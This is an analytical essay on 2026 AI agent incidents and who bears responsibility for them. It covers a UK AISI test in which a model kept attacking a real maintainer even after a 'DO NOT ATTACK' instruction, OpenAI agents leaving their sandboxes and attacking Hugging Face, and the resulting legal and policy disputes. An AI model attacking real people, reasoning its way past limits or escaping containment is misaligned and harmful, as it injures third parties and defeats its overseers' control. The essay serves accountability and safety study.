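Anthropic kept its promise to let the institute test its models, and both sides shared their findings afterwards. The institute went further than the declarations required by publishing an account of its own mistakes. It had recommended in its guidelines that testers adapt the sandbox to each test, and it clearly did not do this well enough in July. It therefore failed to follow its own advice, but it did not break a promise to another government.

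The clearest breach was of GitHub's terms of service. GitHub confirmed that some of the agents' actions had violated them, so those terms covered the conduct better than the declarations did.

The maintainer, who had no duty under any of these texts, did more to prevent harm than anyone who had one.

### How much of the blame belongs to the model

Anthropic was responsible for the model and the institute for the test, so dividing the blame between them depends partly on why Mythos 5 attacked. There is a good argument for blaming the test. In several runs, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe it had to go outside its limits to solve the challenge. The institute had not told it to avoid deceiving people or attacking real websites. Mythos 5 also often described its targets as simulated people who were part of the exercise, as one might expect in a hacking simulation.

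But the model attacked in some runs even though it had the instructions to solve the task properly. The institute also investigated whether Mythos 5 would have stopped with better information. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) took the model's summary of its work from just before it submitted the malicious code and added as many as 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was real and had nothing to do with the test. They then let the model continue in a simulation where it could not reach anyone.

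When asked directly after about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it resumed the task, it continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16 additions. The researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", and Mythos 5 still attacked in three of 25 samples.

This is fairly strong evidence that clearer information would not have been enough, though an explicit prohibition would probably have helped a great deal. The researchers put their prohibition in the model's summary. A tester would normally put it in the original instructions, and a model might follow it more reliably there.

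The model's reasoning was also poor. For example, it treated a file written for AI coding assistants as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although a human who uses such assistants would have one too. Järviniemi and colleagues think the evidence supports "motivated reasoning", in which the model reaches whatever conclusion lets it continue. This is plausible, but it is hard to tell what a model believed from what it wrote.

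The institute was investigating its own incident, so it had some reason to emphasise the model's faults. But Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". A company trying to shift the blame would not describe its own product that way. The institute is also giving METR the transcripts for an independent review.

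Six of the seven models that the researchers compared in this experiment, including two from OpenAI, frequently attacked in situations where they said, if asked, that an attack would harm real people. The exception was Anthropic's newer Claude Opus 5.5, but the researchers suspect that it behaved better partly because it more often recognised that it might be in a test.

Both organisations contributed to the incident. Anthropic supplied a model that did not reliably apply its own judgement about harm, and the institute gave that model access to the public without monitoring it closely. The institute accepted part of this in August, writing that its design choices had "to some degree" enabled the behaviour. Anthropic was less direct in its first statement, quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). The company said the incident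 "underscores the need for a broader conversation" about testing capable agents safely. That was true, but the statement did not describe what Anthropic would do differently.

### When the overseer creates the risk

In the Hugging Face case, responsibility is easy to assign even though the duties were vague, because OpenAI built the models, chose the test, ran it on its own systems and stood to gain from the results. Several governments then investigated from outside.

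In the British case, the government body that was supposed to check developers created much of the danger. At Bletchley, governments promised to evaluate models and fund that work, but they never discussed how a government tester should protect the public from its own tests. They seem to have assumed that more testing would mean more safety. This is less true for agents than for a model answering biology questions, because an agent can hurt someone while failing a test.

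The institute detected the incident, investigated it and decided what to publish. It handled this well, but another government body might not have disclosed the incident, and no declaration would have given outsiders a right to know about it. METR, a private organisation, is now the outside check on the institute, as it was on OpenAI, but it has no legal powers over the institute and no duty to review the institute's next accident.

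The two cases also differ under international law. OpenAI's conduct does not normally count as conduct of the United States, but the institute's counts as conduct of the United Kingdom because it is part of the British government. If the attack had succeeded and damaged a company abroad, that company's government could have complained about Britain's own conduct without arguing that Britain had failed to regulate someone else. It would still have had to identify an international obligation that Britain had breached, and a promise made at Bletchley would not count as one.

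The institute had changed its defaults by October. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) accepts that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models "behave as expected". Staff must now justify giving a test internet access, and the institute is introducing monitoring that can block an agent's actions during a test. These are sensible rules, and the Bletchley governments could have adopted similar ones for all their institutes.

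### What the Paris Call would have added

OpenAI, Hugging Face, Anthropic and the United Kingdom signed the Paris Call four months later, so nobody's conduct in July could have breached it. It is still reasonable to ask what would have changed if the Call had come before the incidents.

The clause on incident alerts, which covers AI control incidents, early signs of serious harm and sharing between companies, would have been the most useful addition. Bonta alleges that OpenAI ignored obvious signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had left their sandboxes. If OpenAI had told other AI companies about those signs, Hugging Face might have looked for intruders sooner. But the signatories only recognised the value of sharing such information, so OpenAI could have kept silent without breaking its word.

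The promise on shutdown mechanisms is firmer and covers internal use. It would have required OpenAI to be able to stop its agents, but not to notice what they were doing or to stop them by a certain point. In the British test, the institute had the off switch and used it within an hour of the alert, but nobody was watching on the first day.

Developers also committed to disclose their models' known risks. By July, OpenAI may well have known that its agents sometimes broke out of tests. If so, the commitment would have given critics good reason to ask why it had not told anyone.

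The Paris Call would have changed less for the institute. The government would have agreed to publish non-sensitive findings, which the institute did anyway. The shutdown promise applies to developers, so a government tester that removes a model's safeguards has no matching duty to contain it. Hugging Face would have gained no right to compensation, and neither would the maintainer if the attack had succeeded.

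### California's case against OpenAI

California Attorney General Bonta opened a formal investigation in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). A coalition of 15 states also demanded transparency from the company (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*).

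On 16 November, a week after the Paris signing, Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, reports that the suit is based mainly on California's Unfair Competition Law and the law of public nuisance. Both are much older than SB 53, the state's frontier AI law, and neither depends on how much computation a model used or whether anyone was physically injured.

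Under the competition law, the state must prove that OpenAI's business practices were unlawful, unfair or likely to deceive the public. Bonta alleges that OpenAI promised strong safeguards while testing models it knew to be dangerous, with protections removed, in an environment the models could exploit. The deception claim is probably simpler, because a court can compare OpenAI's public statements with its internal records. The state can win penalties without showing that a particular customer relied on the statements and lost money.

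The nuisance claim looks harder to prove. The state must show that OpenAI is responsible for a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares. Hugging Face is one company, and a break-in there does not obviously injure everyone. Bonta argues that the testing practices endanger critical infrastructure, institutions and the public, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. A judge would have to accept that a danger of future attacks is serious enough to count as such an interference.

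The state alleges that OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That number helps the state because, if it is accurate, the Hugging Face incident looks more like the worst result of a regular practice than a freak accident. But "lost control" could cover anything from a harmless deviation to an attack on a third party, so the state will need to show what those incidents involved.

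Access to that information has been part of the dispute. Bonta says OpenAI answered subpoenas with "just a smattering" of public material, blog posts and redacted messages, and refused to describe all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office. METR's investigation cannot settle this disagreement because it did not cover OpenAI's handling of the incident.

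The state also calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit seems to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had since published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that act against its instructions or goals.

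Pusateri has a point about fairness. METR has documented dozens of similar incidents across the major AI companies, and the institute's experiments found the same tendency in Anthropic's models. But the argument also helps the state, since a company cannot easily claim surprise at a problem the whole industry had identified. OpenAI would do better to argue that it knew of the general problem but had good reason to think this particular environment would hold.

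The civil penalty is up to $2,500 per violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the maximum would be $200,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. Counting every misleading statement, or every customer who saw one, could make the total much larger. The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the practices, return money that people and organisations lost, and change how it works. An order to change its testing would probably matter most, because it would last longer than the effect of any fine.

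### Whether shared responsibility helps the claim

OpenAI could defend itself with the language of shared responsibility. It could point out that governments had promised to set the overall framework and that the US government had not finished its own. It could add that Hugging Face was responsible for its own servers and that no declaration required a company to monitor an agent during a test.

These arguments should do little to excuse OpenAI. A flaw in Hugging Face's security would not explain why OpenAI's agents were attacking the company. An unfinished government framework is an even weaker excuse, because the Bletchley participants gave developers a separate responsibility to test models and make them safe.

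The declarations may even help the state a little. At Bletchley in 2023, governments told developers that they had a "particularly strong responsibility" and named loss of control among the dangers, so OpenAI can hardly say that nobody had warned it. Its Seoul promises, published framework and Hiroshima report are also public statements about safety, and Bonta could use any that misdescribed its practice as evidence of deception. Specific statements would be more useful to him than general ones, which gives companies an incentive to keep their promises vague. A court could reduce that incentive by treating broad assurances of safety as misleading when a company knows of serious exceptions.

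The Paris Call could matter when the judge decides what to order. OpenAI had made promises on disclosure, outside evaluation and shutdown a week before the suit, so it would struggle to call an order along those lines unreasonable. The judge would still have to add what the signatories left out, such as how soon OpenAI must warn a victim and at what point it must stop a test.
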